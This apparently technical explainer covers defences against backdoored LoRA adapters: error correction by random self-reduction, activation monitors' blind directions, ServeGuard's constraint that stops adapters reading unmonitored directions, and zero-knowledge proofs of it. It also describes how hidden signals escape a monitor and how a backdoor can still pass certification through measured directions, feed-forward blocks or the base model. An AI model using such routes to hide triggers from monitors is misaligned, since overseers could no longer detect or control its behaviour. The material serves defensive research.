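Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers and keeps only the last two digits of the result. It gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs, including 37 + 45. To avoid the faulty input, the user picks a random number, such as 20, and asks for 37 + 20 and 45 − 20. If the program correctly answers 57 and 25, the user asks for 57 + 25 and gets 82. All three answers will be right about 61% of the time. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

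The method works because a defender can split an addition into other additions chosen at random. The researchers prove similar results for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial, and for some yes-or-no tasks. For a nearly linear task, the defender queries the model at random points on a line through the real input and uses the answers to estimate the correct one. The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of input variables.

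The proofs assume nothing about the model except that it is accurate on average, which the defender can test. They also require the task to have a suitable structure, which nobody has shown for writing code or answering medical questions. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

### Directions that a monitor misses

A developer can also prove a narrower claim than the absence of all backdoors, for example that an adapter doesn't respond to signals a particular monitor would miss. A monitor that reads a model's activations usually measures only some directions in the residual stream, so changes along directions it doesn't measure leave its measurements exactly the same.

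Suppose the toy model's stream is (3, 5) and the monitor measures only the first coordinate. As a matrix, the monitor is M = (1, 0), and its measurement is 1 × 3 + 0 × 5 = 3. If a hidden signal changes the stream to (3, 7), the measurement is still 3, so no analysis of the monitor's measurements can detect the signal. *Stealth Is a Relation, Not a Property* (2026) proves for linear observers in general that adding another monitor may reduce the number of blind directions the monitors share but can't increase it.

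An adapter can respond to the signal that the monitor misses. A LoRA adapter has two thin matrices, A, which reads from the stream, and B, which writes the result. If A is (1, 1), it reads 8 without the signal and 10 with it, so the adapter's output changes even though the monitor's measurement stays the same.

*ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) proposes building adapters that can't respond to a signal the monitor misses. The publisher has to construct A as CM for some matrix C. In the toy example, C is a single number. If C is 2, then A is (2, 0), which gives 6 with or without the signal. No value of C would give (1, 1), because C × (1, 0) always has a zero in second place. In general, if the monitor measures a signal x as zero (Mx = 0), the adapter's response is also zero whatever B is, because BAx = BCMx = 0.

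ServeGuard applies this to attention layers, which use query and key matrices to determine which earlier tokens matter and a value matrix to extract information from them. A monitor based on the queries and keys of one attention head (one of several parallel units in a layer) misses 640 of the 768 directions in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. An adapter that changes the value matrix can still use those directions.

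Using the blind directions isn't a sign of tampering. An honestly trained adapter had 88% of its strength in them, and a random one had 91%. The measures of blind-direction use that Dahlem and Vieira tried didn't reveal tampering, but their conclusion that detection from weights is "uninformative" goes too far. In another of their tests, a detector trained on labelled adapters had an AUROC of 0.96 for conspicuous backdoors, though only 0.65 for stealthy ones.

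### Proving what an adapter can read

Anyone who has the adapter and the public base model can compute M and check directly whether A = CM. A zero-knowledge proof lets other people check it too, such as a regulator who isn't allowed to have A. It convinces them that a statement is true without revealing the secret numbers behind it. (*VeriLoRA* (2025) uses such a proof for a different statement, that the publisher carried out the fine-tuning calculation correctly.)

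The publisher first commits to A and C by publishing a hash of them combined with a secret random number. A program then derives ten random lists of numbers from the commitment, so the publisher can't prepare for them. For each list r, the publisher proves that (A − CM)r = 0. Suppose a dishonest publisher in the toy example uses A = (2, 1) and C = 2. Then A − CM is (0, 1), and the list (4, 7) gives 7 instead of 0. The fraud would pass the check for a list only if the list's second number were zero. Each number has about 8,000 possible values, so the chance of passing all ten checks is about one in 2^130.

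Creating a proof for one layer of GPT-2 took 6.4 seconds, and checking it took 96 milliseconds. Adding the secret commitment raised these times to 48 seconds and 347 milliseconds. For all 12 layers, creating the proof with the commitment took 555 seconds and checking it took 4.1 seconds. In one test, the check rejected an adapter Dahlem and Vieira built to change a chosen word's score by 31 times its natural variation using a blind direction.

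In a small experiment, the restriction hardly affected what adapters could learn. Dahlem and Vieira trained adapters for Qwen2.5-0.5B on an instruction-following task and let them read only a quarter of the directions in the stream. The table compares three ways to choose those directions.

| Directions that the monitor measures | Share of the normal improvement from training | Base model's remaining response to blind directions |
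|---|---|---|
| Those that most affect the base model's value matrix | 99.1% | 0% |
| Queries and keys, with extra directions added | 98.4% | 43% |
| Random directions | 98.4% | 89% |

A second instruction-following task gave similar results. Nobody has tested whether larger models or harder tasks would lose more.

### What the certificate excludes

A valid certificate shows that the adapter adds no response, on any input, to signals in the declared monitor's blind directions. No behavioural test could establish this. But the base model may already respond to such signals, as the last column of the table shows. A certificate based on a random monitor can be valid and still provide almost no protection, so a buyer has to ask which monitor the certificate refers to.

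The adapter can still have a backdoor that uses directions the monitor measures. In the toy example, a trigger that changes the stream from (3, 5) to (9, 5) raises the certified adapter's reading from 6 to 18, and B can turn that difference into a harmful output. The monitor's measurement also rises, from 3 to 9, but this reveals the backdoor only if someone recognises 9 as suspicious. Dahlem and Vieira built such an adapter for GPT-2, and it passed every check even though its effect on the model's output was seven times as large for the trigger as for other prompts.

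The measured proofs cover only changes to the value matrices. An attacker could put a backdoor in the feed-forward blocks or in the base model itself without affecting the certificate. The operator also has to run the monitor named in the certificate, including any extra directions, because a simpler attention monitor would miss some directions that the certified adapter can read.
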